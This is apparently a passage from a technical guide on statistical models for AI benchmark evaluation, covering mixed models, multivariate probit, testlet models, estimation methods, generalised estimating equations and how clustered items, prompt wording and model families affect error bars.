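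Whether an effect should be fixed or random depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. An evaluator comparing five named AI models would use fixed effects for the models, but would use random effects for templates to estimate generalised accuracy, which treats the templates as draws from a wider population. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make the AI models random as well in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, because they study how reliably a leaderboard ranks a population of models. Their equation also has random effects for scaffolds (the software that gives an AI model its tools and carries out its actions) and for pairings such as model with scaffold.

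Items are nested in clusters if each belongs to only one cluster, as a question belongs to one passage. AI models and items are crossed if every AI model answers every item. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses both arrangements in one equation, with items nested in benchmarks and AI systems crossed with items. The equation describes the success probability directly, without a link function. The estimated variances are 0.040 for items, 0.026 for benchmarks and 0.004 for systems.

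The covariance of two scores is the sum of the variances of the effects they share. Two systems' scores on the same item have a covariance of 0.040 + 0.026 = 0.066, leaving aside an extra term for differences between interfaces. One system's scores on two items from the same benchmark have a covariance of only 0.026 + 0.004 = 0.030.

Omitting the item effect reduces precision when several AI models answer the same items, because the analysis treats the items' shared difficulty as noise. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, first fitted MMLU-Pro results with only a subject effect. Adding the item effect cut the standard error of the difference between two AI models from 1.57 to 1.30 points.

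### Equivalence with the multivariate probit

Take the results of one AI model with one attempt per item, and drop the item effect, which such data cannot separate from chance. The probit GLMM is then

Pr(s_ic = 1 given u_c) = Φ(β + u_c)

To see that this is a multivariate probit, introduce a latent variable for each item,

z_ic = β + u_c + e_ic

where the e_ic are independent standard normals, and let the score be 1 if z_ic is positive. Given u_c, this happens with probability Φ(β + u_c), so the latent variables reproduce the GLMM exactly.

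The latent variables in a cluster are jointly normal because they are sums of independent normals. Each has variance 1 + τ². Two of them share only u_c, so their covariance is τ². Now divide every latent variable by √(1 + τ²). This leaves all the signs unchanged, and hence all the scores. The rescaled variables have variance 1, and

μ = β/√(1 + τ²)

r = τ²/(1 + τ²)

The correlation is the same for every pair, so the result is a multivariate probit with equal correlations. Conversely, a multivariate probit with equal correlations r, where 0 ≤ r < 1, is equivalent to a GLMM with τ² = r/(1 − r) and β = μ/√(1 − r). A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1, and the correlation of about 0.58 in the study of wheezing children corresponds to τ = 1.18.

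The multivariate probit also allows negative correlations, which a shared random effect cannot produce. Suppose a cluster consists of a statement and its negation, and the AI model must label each as true or false. An AI model that tends to answer "true" regardless of the statement will often get exactly one of the two right. The random-intercept GLMM fits such data best with τ = 0, which treats the items as independent. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke list this restriction among the disadvantages of random-effect models for grouped test items in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*.

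With a logit link, the error e_ic has a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or about 3.29. Hardy and colleagues use this latent form. The latent correlation is then τ²/(τ² + π²/3), so a value of 0.5 requires τ = 1.81 instead of the 1 required with a probit link. Estimates of τ from logit and probit fits are therefore not directly comparable, and either latent correlation needs converting to the score scale before it is used in the design effect.

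### Rasch and testlet models

Educational testing has used closely related models for decades. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the log-odds that person m answers item i correctly are

θ_m − b_i

where θ_m is the person's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. With fixed abilities and normally distributed difficulties, this is the logit GLMM above without clusters: θ_m is β_m, and −b_i is the item effect apart from a constant. Testing agencies more often treat the people as random and the items as fixed, because thousands of candidates sit one short test. A benchmark usually has the opposite shape, with a few AI models and thousands of items. Hardy and colleagues accordingly describe their GLMM as a Rasch model with random items and additional "facets", such as the scaffold.

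The two-parameter model of test theory multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply an item separates strong from weak candidates. It is not strictly a GLMM, because its equation multiplies unknown parameters together.

The Rasch model assumes that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Questions about a shared passage often violate this assumption. Test theorists call such a group a testlet, and Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, add a random effect for it. In its Rasch form, which *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* credits to the psychometricians Wen-Chung Wang and Mark Wilson, the log-odds become

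θ_m − b_i + γ_mc

The testlet effect γ_mc is specific to one person and one passage. A passage about astronomy may suit one person and confuse another of equal ability. The cluster effect u_c in the benchmark GLMM is the same for every AI model. Both effects widen the error bar on one AI model's score, and results from a single AI model let us estimate only their combined variance. When we compare two AI models, u_c cancels on the logit or probit scale, but the γ_mc terms do not. A GLMM for comparing AI models on clustered items should therefore include a model-by-cluster effect if the data can support one.

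Bradlow and colleagues applied the standard model and the testlet model to a published form of the SAT, the US college admission test. In their simulations, the error in the standard model's stated precision depended on how much the testlet effects varied and how the testlets were designed. According to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, an analysis that ignores testlets overstates the precision of ability estimates and the reliability of the test, and biases the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination.

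Fox and colleagues note that estimating the testlet variance requires enough items in each testlet and enough people. A benchmark with three AI models has very few "people", but it may have hundreds of clusters. If the analyst assumes one variance for all the model-by-cluster effects, every cluster adds information about that variance.

### Why the intercept is not the accuracy

In a GLMM, the fixed effect β describes a cluster whose random effect is zero. In a probit model with a cluster effect only, with β = 1 and τ = 1, the typical cluster has a solve rate of Φ(1) ≈ 84%, a cluster one standard deviation easier has Φ(2) ≈ 98%, and a cluster one standard deviation harder has Φ(0) = 50%. The average over clusters is below 84% because the harder cluster is 34 points below the typical one, while the easier cluster is only 14 points above it.

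The latent variables give the exact average. The probability that β + u_c + e_ic is positive, with both u_c and e_ic random, is

p = ∫ Φ(β + u) (1/τ) φ(u/τ) du = Φ( β/√(1 + τ²) )

For β = τ = 1 this is Φ(0.707), or 76%. The gap widens as the clusters become more varied:

| τ | Latent correlation | Cluster one standard deviation harder | Typical cluster | Cluster one standard deviation easier | Average accuracy |
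|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 69% | 84% | 93% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 84% | 98% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16% | 84% | 99.9% | 67% |

Averaging over clusters also changes the differences between AI models. With τ = 1, AI models with β = 1 and β = 0.5 solve 84% and 69% of the items in a typical cluster, a gap of 15 points. Their average accuracies across clusters are 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points. Adding an item effect raises the total variance, so the denominator becomes √(1 + τ² + ω²). The size of β therefore depends on which random effects the equation contains, unlike the size of the coefficients in the multivariate probit.

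The logit has no equally simple formula when the random effects are normal. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, recommend numerical integration or the approximation

logit(p) ≈ β/√(1 + 0.346τ²)

For β = 2 and τ = 2, the typical cluster has a solve rate of 88%. The average solve rate across clusters is 78.5% by the approximation and 77.5% by numerical integration. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* notes that no integration is needed for a model without a link function or for a logit model whose random effects follow a "bridge" distribution.

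Pavlou and colleagues measured how much setting the random effect to zero worsens calibration. They simulated patients in 100 medical centres, fitted a logit GLMM to 1,000 patients from 20 of the centres, and predicted outcomes in the other 80. They repeated this 100 times. If predictions are well calibrated, a regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds has a slope of 1. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the slope was 0.79 with the random effect set to zero and 0.98 when the predictions integrated over it. At a correlation of 0.05, the slopes were 0.95 and 0.97, so setting the effect to zero matters little when clusters are similar.

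### An interval for the average accuracy

An interval for p has to include the uncertainty in both β and τ. Applying Φ to the ends of an interval for β gives an interval for the typical cluster, which is centred in the wrong place for p. In the example with β = τ = 1, raising β by 0.1 raises the average accuracy by about 2.2 points, and raising τ by 0.1 lowers it by about 1.1 points.

The interval is easy to calculate after a Bayesian fit. The analyst computes p from the formula above for each posterior draw of β and τ, then takes the middle 95% of the values. After a maximum-likelihood fit, the analyst can use the delta method, which combines the two slopes just given with the estimated variances and covariance of β and τ. The analyst can also simulate datasets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one and compute p each time.

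This integral gives generalised accuracy because it averages over new clusters. An evaluator who instead wants the AI model's accuracy on a new variant of an existing template can integrate over the posterior distribution of that template's effect, as Pavlou and colleagues do for a new patient in a known medical centre. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator averages the fitted probabilities over the existing items without redrawing their effects.

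When clusters differ in size, the integral can differ from the benchmark score, because the integral weights every cluster equally and the score weights every item equally. Suppose half the repositories in a coding benchmark have one task and a solve rate of 50%, and the other half have 19 tasks and a solve rate of 90%. The average over repositories is 70%, but the average over tasks is 88%. The standard GLMM assumes that cluster size is unrelated to the cluster effect. If they are related, Pavlou and colleagues suggest adding cluster size as a predictor. The analyst must then also weight the predictions by the number of items in each cluster to recover the benchmark score.

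### Estimation

The random effects are unobserved, so the likelihood averages over them. For one AI model and one random effect per cluster, each cluster contributes the same one-dimensional integral as in the one-factor probit. This integral has no convenient closed form, and common estimation methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

**The Laplace approximation** replaces the integrand with a normal curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The area under that curve is known. The approximation is good if a cluster has many items, because the integrand is then close to normal. With two or three items, the integrand can be very lopsided, especially if the AI model solved all of them or none.

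**Adaptive quadrature** approximates an integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at k points around its peak. With k = 1 it is the Laplace approximation, and more points make it more accurate. Stringer and Bilodeau (2022), in *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, prove that a fixed grid of points fails as clusters grow, because the integrand becomes so narrow that the grid can miss its peak.

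The likelihood is a product of one integral per cluster, so small errors that are harmless in a single cluster can become serious when they accumulate over a thousand. According to *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018), the error in the log-likelihood vanishes for the simplest Laplace method if the number of clusters grows more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. A benchmark that grows by adding templates of ten variants each does not meet this condition, but an evaluator must add clusters to estimate τ well.

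Stringer and Bilodeau turn their analysis into a rule. For G clusters, the smallest with m items, the number of points should be at least

k = (3/2) log_m(G) − 2, rounded up

For 100 templates with ten variants each, k is 1 and the Laplace approximation suffices. For 250 problems in ten languages, as in MGSM, k is 2. For 1,000 pairs of items, k is 13. The rule gives no finite value of k if a cluster has only one item.

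They illustrate the rule with data on toenail infections in 294 patients, some of whom had only two visits. The estimated variance of the patient effect was 20.8 with one quadrature point, 13.6 with five, 16.1 with the recommended 11 and 16.0 with 25. Using 11 points took 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.1 for one point. The rule is a guide to the minimum number of points. In Stringer (2023), *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models*, the estimates for the same data do not settle until about 17 points.

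Stringer also simulated 100 to 1,000 clusters of three to nine binary outcomes. The Laplace approximation gave large biases and intervals with poor coverage, especially when clusters were small. Adding quadrature points largely removed both problems. The simulation was demanding because clusters varied widely and the success rate was low, so the problems may be smaller on a typical benchmark.

Software can limit the number of quadrature points. The popular R package lme4 allows more than one only when the GLMM has one grouping factor and one random effect per group, so the GLMM with cluster and item effects is limited to one point, which is the Laplace approximation. If AI models also have random effects, the likelihood no longer separates into one integral per cluster, because each AI model's effect is shared across all the clusters. Stringer's faster version of adaptive quadrature requires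 a single grouping factor for this reason.

**Penalised quasi-likelihood** (PQL) makes further approximations beyond Laplace's. It repeatedly replaces the 0/1 scores with approximately normal working data and fits a linear mixed model to them. PQL is fast and handles complicated groupings, but with binary data it tends to underestimate the variance of the random effects.

In *Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Binary Data*, Benedetti, Platt and Atherton (2014) compared penalised quasi-likelihood (PQL) with adaptive quadrature in 424 simulated scenarios, each with 250 datasets. For 1,500 observations in clusters of two, the median absolute error in the cluster variance was 72% for PQL and 16% for quadrature. In clusters of 20, it was 26% for PQL and 16% for quadrature. With only six clusters, both methods had large errors, 43% for PQL and 48% for quadrature. Quadrature failed to converge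 in 8.8% of fits, compared with 2.3% for PQL. When only one outcome in twenty was positive, quadrature failed to converge in 32% of fits.

An error in τ² has a smaller effect on the error bar when clusters are small. Suppose a probit model has a true τ² of 1, accuracy is 50% and every cluster has two items. If PQL underestimates τ² by 72%, the estimated latent correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.22 and the design effect from 1.33 to 1.14, which makes the error bar about 8% too narrow. The same error would have a much larger effect on a prediction of how often the AI model solves both items.

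**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) draws the random effects and the parameters in turn, as in data augmentation for the multivariate probit. It avoids computing the likelihood integral, so one model can include both nested and crossed effects. Hardy and colleagues chose Bayesian estimation because leaderboards omit many combinations of AI model and scaffold. Variance estimates from such sparse data are unstable, especially when nearly all tasks succeed or nearly all fail. Their priors stabilise the estimates, but each of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset has only two or three scaffolds, so estimates of the scaffold variance depend heavily on the prior or on information from other benchmarks.

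Having few clusters also affects maximum likelihood, even when the integral is exact. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* notes that the estimated cluster variance is then biased, and that restricted maximum likelihood reduces this bias for continuous outcomes. In a linear model with 12 equal clusters, ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variance of the cluster averages by a twelfth, or about 8%. In weakly clustered binary data, the estimated cluster variance can also be exactly zero, which software reports as a singular fit.

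| Method | Treatment of the integral | Known problem with binary data |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised quasi-likelihood | Replaces scores with approximately normal data | Underestimates cluster variance, most severely in small clusters |
| Laplace approximation | Replaces each integrand with a normal curve | Bias and poor coverage with many small clusters |
| Adaptive quadrature | Sums over k points around each peak | Cost rises steeply with several effects per cluster; some fits fail to converge |
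| MCMC | Draws the random effects | Slow; sensitive to the prior when groups are few |

*Fast and Accurate Binary Response Mixed Model Analysis via Expectation Propagation* (2018) proposes another method, which approximates the likelihood without numerical integration if the link is a probit.

### Generalised estimating equations

Many evaluators need only the average accuracy and its error bar. Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced generalised estimating equations (GEE) in 1986 for this kind of problem. The analyst specifies a regression for the average success probability and a "working" correlation matrix for the scores in a cluster. The working matrix determines how much weight each score receives. A "sandwich" formula then computes the standard error from the observed deviations in each cluster. If the regression is right and the clusters are independent, the estimate and its standard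 error are valid in large samples even when the working matrix is wrong.

For a plain average, the simplest choice is to treat the scores as independent in the working matrix. The estimate is then s̄, and its sandwich variance is

(1/n²) Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )²

Expanding the square gives the squared deviation of every item plus the product of the deviations for every pair of items in the same cluster. For 0/1 scores, the squared deviations sum to n s̄(1 − s̄), which divided by n² is the naive variance. The remaining products give the sum over pairs in the cluster-robust formula. The cluster-robust standard error of a benchmark score is therefore a special case of GEE.

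Using the same working correlation ρ for all pairs of items in a cluster changes the estimate itself if cluster sizes differ. A cluster of m items has weight m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.3, a cluster of 19 items counts about three times as much as a cluster of one, instead of 19 times as much. This weighting is efficient if all clusters have the same expected accuracy. Otherwise the estimate moves away from the headline score, and the independent working matrix is safer.

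A GEE coefficient describes the average over clusters, so the difference between typical and average accuracy does not arise. In Pavlou and colleagues' simulation, GEE predictions for new centres were about as well calibrated as those of the correctly integrated GLMM. But GEE, like the cluster-robust standard error, does not specify a joint distribution, and it cannot separate the variance between clusters from the variance between items.

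Missing results are another reason to prefer a GLMM. Pavlou and colleagues point out that standard GEE requires missingness to depend only on the predictors. Suppose an evaluator saves money by abandoning a repository after the AI model fails its first five tasks. The remaining scores then over-represent easy repositories, and GEE overestimates accuracy. A correctly specified GLMM can allow for this because it uses the five failures to estimate that repository's effect.

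### The linear mixed model and the cluster-robust formula

A linear mixed model omits the link function and treats the 0/1 scores as if they were continuous. It can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, but it gives the average accuracy directly. Mandujano Reyes uses it to connect random effects with Miller's cluster-robust standard error. For AI model m, write

s_icm = μ + α_m + u_c + ε_icm

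where α_m is the AI model's fixed effect, the ε_icm are independent, and u_c has variance κ. Two items in the same cluster share only u_c, so their covariance is κ. A cluster of m_c items has m_c(m_c − 1) ordered pairs, and together the pairs add

(1/n²) Σ_c m_c(m_c − 1) κ

to the variance of the average. Miller's formula estimates the same quantity by adding up the observed products of deviations. In expectation, and apart from a small-sample correction, the two therefore agree if κ is the same for every pair of items in every cluster.

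Mandujano Reyes warns that the cluster-robust formula and the mixed model can disagree if correlations differ between clusters, for example because some passages have highly redundant questions and others do not. The formula uses each cluster's own deviations, but the mixed model applies one pooled κ to all clusters.

Equal cluster sizes remove this problem for the error bar. In that case, restricted maximum likelihood gives the average a squared standard error of

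Σ_c (s̄_c − s̄)² / ( G(G − 1) )

where s̄_c is the accuracy in cluster c. This is exactly the cluster-robust variance with the G/(G − 1) correction, whatever the correlations inside the clusters, as long as the estimate of κ is above zero.

The pooling matters when clusters differ in size. Suppose half the clusters have two items with a covariance of 0.02, and the other half have 20 items with a covariance of 0.08. A pooled κ of 0.05 would understate the total covariance by 37%, because nearly all the pairs are in the large clusters. The mixed model also gives large clusters less weight per item, as GEE does with equal working correlations, so it may estimate a different average.

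The methods also differ if items in a cluster are negatively correlated, like the statement and its negation. The cluster-robust standard error can then fall below the naive one, whereas the mixed model sets κ to zero and treats the items as independent.

Mandujano Reyes recommends comparing the two standard errors to check for uneven correlation. But the comparison would not detect it on a benchmark with ten variants of every template, because the two standard errors agree even if the variants of some templates are much more strongly correlated than those of others.

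## What benchmark data can and cannot identify

Data identify a quantity if different values of it would produce different patterns in the data, so that enough data of the same kind would reveal its value. Statisticians mostly use the multivariate probit and the GLMM on data with many independent subjects and a few outcomes for each. The wheezing study, for instance, had 537 children and only six correlations. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) simulates a similar case, in which 300 or 3,000 people take five medical tests. Under one common prior, the total error in the correlations among diseased people was less than half as large with 3,000 people as with 300, even though there were only ten correlations to estimate.

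Benchmarks usually have the opposite shape, with hundreds or thousands of outcomes and few subjects. What an evaluator can estimate depends on whether the data include only multiple items or also multiple runs, AI models and prompts.

### One AI model, one run

A single run on 1,000 items is one draw of a 1,000-dimensional vector. An unrestricted probit matrix for those items has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 latent correlations, and the run supplies only one pair of scores for each. Suppose every item has a latent mean of zero, and the latent correlation is 1 between two items with the same score and −1 between a solved item and a failed one. The model then gives the observed scores a probability of 1/2, whatever they are. It fits far better than independence with the same means, but it is useless for predicting anything else.

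A restriction helps if it makes many parts of the data depend on the same parameter. With 100 templates of ten variants each, a single within-template correlation applies to 4,500 pairs of items in 100 independent clusters. If the average scores of G equal-sized clusters are roughly normal, their estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(G − 1)), which is 14% for 100 templates and 43% for 12 repositories. The relative standard error of the error bar is about half as large, at 7% and 21%.

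Translated benchmarks can support a richer correlation matrix. An evaluator can treat MGSM's 250 problems as subjects and their eleven language versions, including English, as outcomes. The data then have a layout like the wheezing study's, with 55 correlations, one for each pair of languages. Template variants do not allow this, because the third variant of one template does not correspond to the third variant of another.

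A common correlation for all 55 pairs of languages would probably fit badly. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted item response models to the answers of about 100 AI models, separately for each language. The difficulties of the MGSM problems had a rank correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Across all eleven languages, agreement between the rankings of problems by difficulty was 0.54, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was only about 0.18 when problems were ranked by how sharply they separated strong AI models from weak ones. Within a language, estimates from two halves of the AI models agreed strongly, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences between languages.

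The instability came from particular items. The standard deviation of a problem's difficulty rank across languages averaged 48.5 places, but ranged from 2.8 to 91.8 for individual problems. Dhar and colleagues also tested whether half the items could reproduce the ranking of AI models on the full benchmark. On Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, the rank correlation for AI models outside the fitting sample was almost perfect when items were selected by difficulty alone, but fell to 0.69 when the selection also used discrimination and guessing parameters. Item models with these additional parameters fitted better within a language, but the parameters transferred poorly.

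### Influences that all the items share

The error bar on an AI model's accuracy describes how much the accuracy would vary if the evaluator drew new items and tested the same AI model again. The AI model's ability influences its score on every item, but that ability would be the same in every repetition. It therefore creates no covariance between the item scores and does not make the whole benchmark one large cluster.

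The calculation changes if the claim is about a training method. Each repetition would involve a new training run, and an unusually good run would raise the scores on all items together. If accuracy varies between training runs with standard deviation σ, the variance of the score gains a term σ² that is not divided by the number of items. The evaluator cannot estimate σ from one trained model, and so has to train and test several models.

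When every item uses the same prompt wording, the scores cannot separate the effect of that wording from the AI model's ability. Suppose one AI model solves 67% of items on average over all reasonable wordings, but the evaluator's wording raises its accuracy to 70%. Another AI model solves 70% under every wording. If the two models have the same probability of solving each item under the evaluator's wording, their scores have exactly the same distribution, so no statistic computed from those scores could distinguish the models, even with a million items.

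More items do reduce the rest of the error. If wordings shift accuracy with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error at 70% accuracy for independent items is:

| Items | Naive standard error (points) | Standard error including wording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 |

An evaluator can leave out the prompt-wording term if the claim is only about accuracy under one published prompt, just as they can leave out variation between training runs if the claim is only about one trained model.

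### One AI model, many runs

Repeated runs, unlike a single run, can separate an item's difficulty from chance. If an AI model solves an item in a share x̂ of K runs, then x̂(1 − x̂)K/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the chance variance for that item. The standard error for benchmark accuracy can be calculated from the average of these estimates over the items. With repeated runs, a GLMM can include an item effect as well as a cluster effect.

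Repeated runs of one AI model do not provide the independent subjects that the multivariate probit needs. When the items are fixed, a correlation between two items across runs measures whether the model tends to solve both in the same runs. Ali found no groups of items that tended to be solved together when every answer had its own random seed. The correlations in a probit matrix for such runs would be near zero, even if the items came from templates that differed greatly in difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, similarly point out that repeated queries to one AI model may reduce noise but do not add independent respondents.

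Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both kinds of correlation in the same data. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight AI models to 529 questions that ask for rough estimates of quantities. They scored each answer by its error in orders of magnitude, a continuous outcome. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same AI model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula for effective sample size, 30 such answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. After they subtracted the AI model's average error on each question in each batch of runs, the correlation between answers was between −0.01 and 0.03.

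The study also shows that varying the prompt can reveal its effect. Some batches used a different version of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the average for each question, and not the average for each batch, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65 for one AI model because all the answers in a batch shared the effect of its prompt. With a single prompt version, that effect would have been included in the average and could not have been detected.

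### Many AI models on the same items

With many AI models, an analyst can treat each model as a subject and each item as an outcome, but no published study appears to fit a full multivariate probit jointly to benchmark items. Takayama and Shimizu come closest. For all 57 subject areas in MMLU, they used two-by-two tables of right and wrong answers to estimate the latent correlation, called a tetrachoric correlation, between every pair of usable items. They then replaced the pairwise estimates with the nearest valid correlation matrix.

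The right-or-wrong data came from only about 79 AI models per subject. In the "miscellaneous" subject, the 711 items have 252,405 pairwise correlations, more than four for every score in the data. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted a single common factor to the matrix of these correlations, the fitted correlations typically differed from those in the matrix by 0.49. For the same items, they differed by only 0.08 when the matrix came from the probabilities that about 6,480 AI models assigned to the correct answers. Sampling noise probably accounts for much of the gap between these two figures, but the two kinds of data also behave differently. In their simulation of a single ability, the first component explained 49% of the variance in the matrix from right-or-wrong answers and 100% in the matrix from exact probabilities.

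Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested even fewer AI models, 29, on 428 multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The matrix of 91,378 tetrachoric correlations was not positive definite, so they had to abandon factor analysis. They compared simpler correlations instead and found that, after allowing for general ability, items in the same academic subject were hardly more correlated than items in different subjects. Simulations with 29 AI models indicated that this method would have detected clearly distinct subject abilities but could have missed small differences.

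Other work uses summaries of these correlations that are easier to estimate. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) averages each item's tetrachoric correlations with all other items to look for flawed ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) instead correlates AI models across items, using the models' yes-or-no judgements of confidence. This layout suits the multivariate probit much better because 20 AI models and 1,000 independent items give 190 correlations to estimate, with the 1,000 items as subjects. The correlations then describe dependence between AI models, which is useful for comparing them.

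When the AI models are the subjects, the correlations between items are also different from those that widen one AI model's error bar. Write the latent variable for AI model m and item i in template c as

z_mi = θ_m + u_c + v_i + γ_mc + e_mi

where θ_m is ability, u_c and v_i are the template and item effects, γ_mc is the model-by-template effect and e_mi is independent noise. Let their variances be 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The latent correlations are then:

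| What varies | Two items from the same template | Two items from different templates |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, with the items fixed | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Templates and items, with one AI model fixed | 0.33 | 0 |

Differences in ability produce most of the correlation in the first row, but they do not affect the error bar on one AI model. A template that is hard for every AI model widens that error bar, but in the first row it changes only the average scores on its items, not the correlation. Only γ_mc contributes to both rows. A tetrachoric correlation across AI models is therefore the wrong number to put into the design effect, even after conversion to the score scale.

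A GLMM can estimate the separate variances from the same data. More templates improve the estimate of the variance of u_c, while more AI models help to separate it from the variance of γ_mc. With enough AI models, a GLMM can also fit more complicated patterns. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five benchmarks with 1,823 to 5,000 AI models each and chose the number of common dimensions by how well those dimensions predicted unseen answers. They chose eight for the commonsense test WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU, so a single ability factor was a considerable simplification.

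### Dependence between AI models

All these estimates treat the AI models as independent subjects, but many share a developer, a base model or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two AI models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 AI models on one leaderboard, the average rate was 42%, compared with the 13% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Among 71 AI models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% expected at random.

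High agreement does not by itself prove that AI models are dependent subjects. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two independently developed AI models would then choose the same wrong option on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both get wrong. People who sit an exam separately also tend to choose the same misleading option.

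Higher agreement between related AI models is better evidence. In the same study's regression, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on the first. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the regression controlled for these factors. This association is harder to interpret because their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with particularly tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys.

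Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight AI models from five families on false statements. They read the verdicts from the AI models' internal activations with simple classifiers. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If two AI models have error rates p_1 and p_2 and their errors have a correlation of ρ_12, the probability that both are wrong is

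p_1 p_2 + ρ_12 √( p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2) )

If two AI models each have an error rate of 10%, the probability that both are wrong on the same item is 1% under independence, 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26 (different families) and 4.2% at 0.36 (same family). Choosing AI models from different families therefore removes only part of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different AI models, and no detectable increase within families. Each study had only 15 AI models, with few pairs from the same family, so the two results may not conflict.

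Zheng and Yang have much more data on families. After adjusting for the AI models' abilities, they estimated how much each item favours particular families. The item effects were similar in two halves of the data that had no model owners in common. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects and rescored AI models from owners whose data had not been used to select those items. They compared pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one point of each other. On four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs changed order, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random subsets of the same size and similar composition. On the fifth, WinoGrande, they changed order no more often than with random subsets. On the other four, pairs from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random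 subsets, so family differences explain only part of the result.

Families therefore act like clusters of AI models. Suppose 80 AI models come from eight families of ten, and their errors correlate at 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, as Gorbett and colleagues found. Holding the items fixed removes the 0.26 that all pairs share and leaves a within-family correlation of 0.10/0.74, or about 0.135. The design effect for an item's average solve rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.135 = 2.2, so the 80 AI models provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. This affects estimates of item difficulty and claims about AI models in general.

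### Many AI models, several prompts

If every AI model answers every item under each of several wordings, the latent variable can include three further effects:

w_p + a_mp + b_ip

Here w_p is the effect of wording p on all AI models, a_mp is the additional effect on AI model m, and b_ip is the additional effect on item i. Adding independent items averages out only b_ip. With data from one AI model, the analyst can estimate only the combined variance of w_p and a_mp, which is enough for that model's error bar. Estimating the two variances separately requires several models. The separate estimates matter when comparing models, because w_p largely cancels when two models receive the same wording.

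The number of wordings limits how precisely the data can identify the standard deviation of w_p. Suppose four wordings produce average accuracies with a standard deviation of one point, and item noise is negligible. If wording effects are normal, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 points. With 20 wordings, it would run from 0.76 to 1.46. Adding AI models does not narrow these intervals, but it does improve the estimate of the standard deviation of a_mp. With 15 independent AI models and four wordings, an estimate of one point has an interval of about 0.82 to 1.27.

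Each AI model must also be tested with each wording. If each AI model has its own prompt, a high score may reflect the AI model, the prompt or a good match between them. Takayama and Shimizu had this problem when they combined two MMLU leaderboards with different testing procedures. Only 22 of their 6,544 entries appeared on both. Those AI models tended to have higher estimated abilities on the leaderboard that recorded right-or-wrong answers than on the one that recorded probabilities. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers removed much of the gap in average scores, but the remaining differences varied in size and direction. The leaderboards differed in their prompts, their method of generating answers and possibly the versions of the AI models, so the data could not isolate the effect of wording.

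### How the sampling of clusters determines the error bar

The data can show that items in a cluster are correlated, but not whether the standard error should account for that correlation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that this depends on how the sample was drawn. If a researcher estimates average income by drawing people at random from a whole country, the ordinary standard error is correct even if incomes are correlated within regions, and the cluster-robust standard error is too large. The cluster-robust standard error is appropriate if the researcher first draws a few regions and then surveys people only in those.

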